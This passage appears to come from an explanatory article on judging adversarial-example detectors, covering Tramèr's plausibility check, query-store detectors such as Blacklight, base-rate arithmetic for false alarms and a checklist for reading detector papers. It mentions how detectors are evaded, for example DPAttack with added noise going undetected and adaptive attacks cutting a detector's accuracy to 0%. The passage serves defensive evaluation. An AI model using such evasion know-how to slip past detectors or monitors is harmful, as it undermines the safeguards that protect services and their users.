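He then compares this figure with the best known classifier at half the distance. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and had a clean error rate of 5%, which implies at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 4.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% at a distance of 2.0. Either the detector's designers had made an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or they had tested it with attacks that were too weak.

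Tramèr checked 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then known, in most cases by a wide margin. For NIC, one of the 12, the CIFAR-10 results implied at least 96% robust accuracy against perturbations of 2/255, while the best classifier reached 85%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an adaptive attack.

The check shows only that a claim is implausible, because a slow classifier might in principle be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it would be, because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does.

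Passing the check doesn't make a detector secure either. The detector from *The Odds are Odd* passed, with an implied accuracy of 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detector's accuracy under attack to 0%.

On CIFAR-10, the three error rates of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier are about 6%, 57% and 7%, which leaves roughly 30% robust accuracy at 8/255. This is far below the 79% that Tramèr gives for classifiers at 4/255, so the claim is plausible. By the reverse argument, a slow detector built from that classifier would reach 79% at 8/255, so there is much room for improvement.

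The proof doesn't cover query stores, because it applies only to detectors that always give the same answer to the same image, and a query store's answer depends on earlier queries. The search in step 2 would send the store many near-copies, which it is designed to refuse. Emptying the store before each query wouldn't help, because an empty store accepts every image, including a finished adversarial one.

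Chen and colleagues switched to judging sequences of queries because single images had proved so difficult to judge. Detectors that store past queries have a different limit. Hooda and colleagues measured how catching more noisy queries also means rejecting more legitimate ones.

### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that passes these tests may raise too many false alarms to be useful. If p is the share of images that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

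p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

AmI's published detection rate was 94%, and its false positive rate was 9.91%. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 images include 100 attacks, and AmI flags 94 of them. It also flags about 9,900 of the 99,900 clean images, so only 94 of 9,994 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

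Published precision figures can hide this problem, because precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on the proportion of adversarial images in the test set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports precision on test sets that are half adversarial. On such a set, a detector that catches 98% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones has a precision of 98%, but if only one image in 1,000 is adversarial, its precision is less than 5%.

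A query store with a false positive rate of 0.2% refuses about 2,000 honest queries out of a million a day. Suppose one ordinary attack sends 1,000 queries and the store flags 64% to 99% of them, as Blacklight did on CIFAR-10. About a quarter to a third of the refused queries then come from the attack. If the attacker instead uses DPAttack with added noise, which Blacklight never detected, all of the refused queries are honest.

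The harm to honest customers depends on what follows a refusal. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 100 queries a day has an 18% chance each day of at least one refusal, so banning accounts at the first refusal would ban many honest customers. The chance of five or more refusals in a day is about two in a million. But false alarms tend to come in runs, for example when a fixed camera sends many similar images, so a rule based on five refusals would still ban some honest customers.

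Readers should also check how a paper defines "false positive rate". Lee and colleagues use the term for the share of flagged queries that are harmless, so their 6% and 42% can't be compared with Blacklight's 0.2%.

### A checklist for reading a detector paper

1. Attacker: look for a stated goal, level of knowledge and perturbation bound. Distrust any design that depends on secrecy.
2. Clean data: look for a false positive rate measured on thousands of new images, including noisy ones. AUROC alone is not enough.
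3. Simple attacks: look for several confidence levels and repeated attempts.
4. Adaptive attacks: look for attacks on the detector's own score, at least one of them without gradients, that succeed nearly every time when the bound is very large.
5. Strength of the attack: look for a planted-example score, in both versions, next to the score of a random search.
6. Plausibility: for a detector that judges single images, add up the three error rates and compare the result with the best current classifier at half the distance.
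7. Query stores: look for attacks that continue after refusals, with total queries, flagged queries, accounts, time and money per success.
8. Alarms: recalculate the share of real alarms for the number of attacks you expect.
9. Code: look for a released detector and trained model, so that other people can attack exactly what the designers tested.
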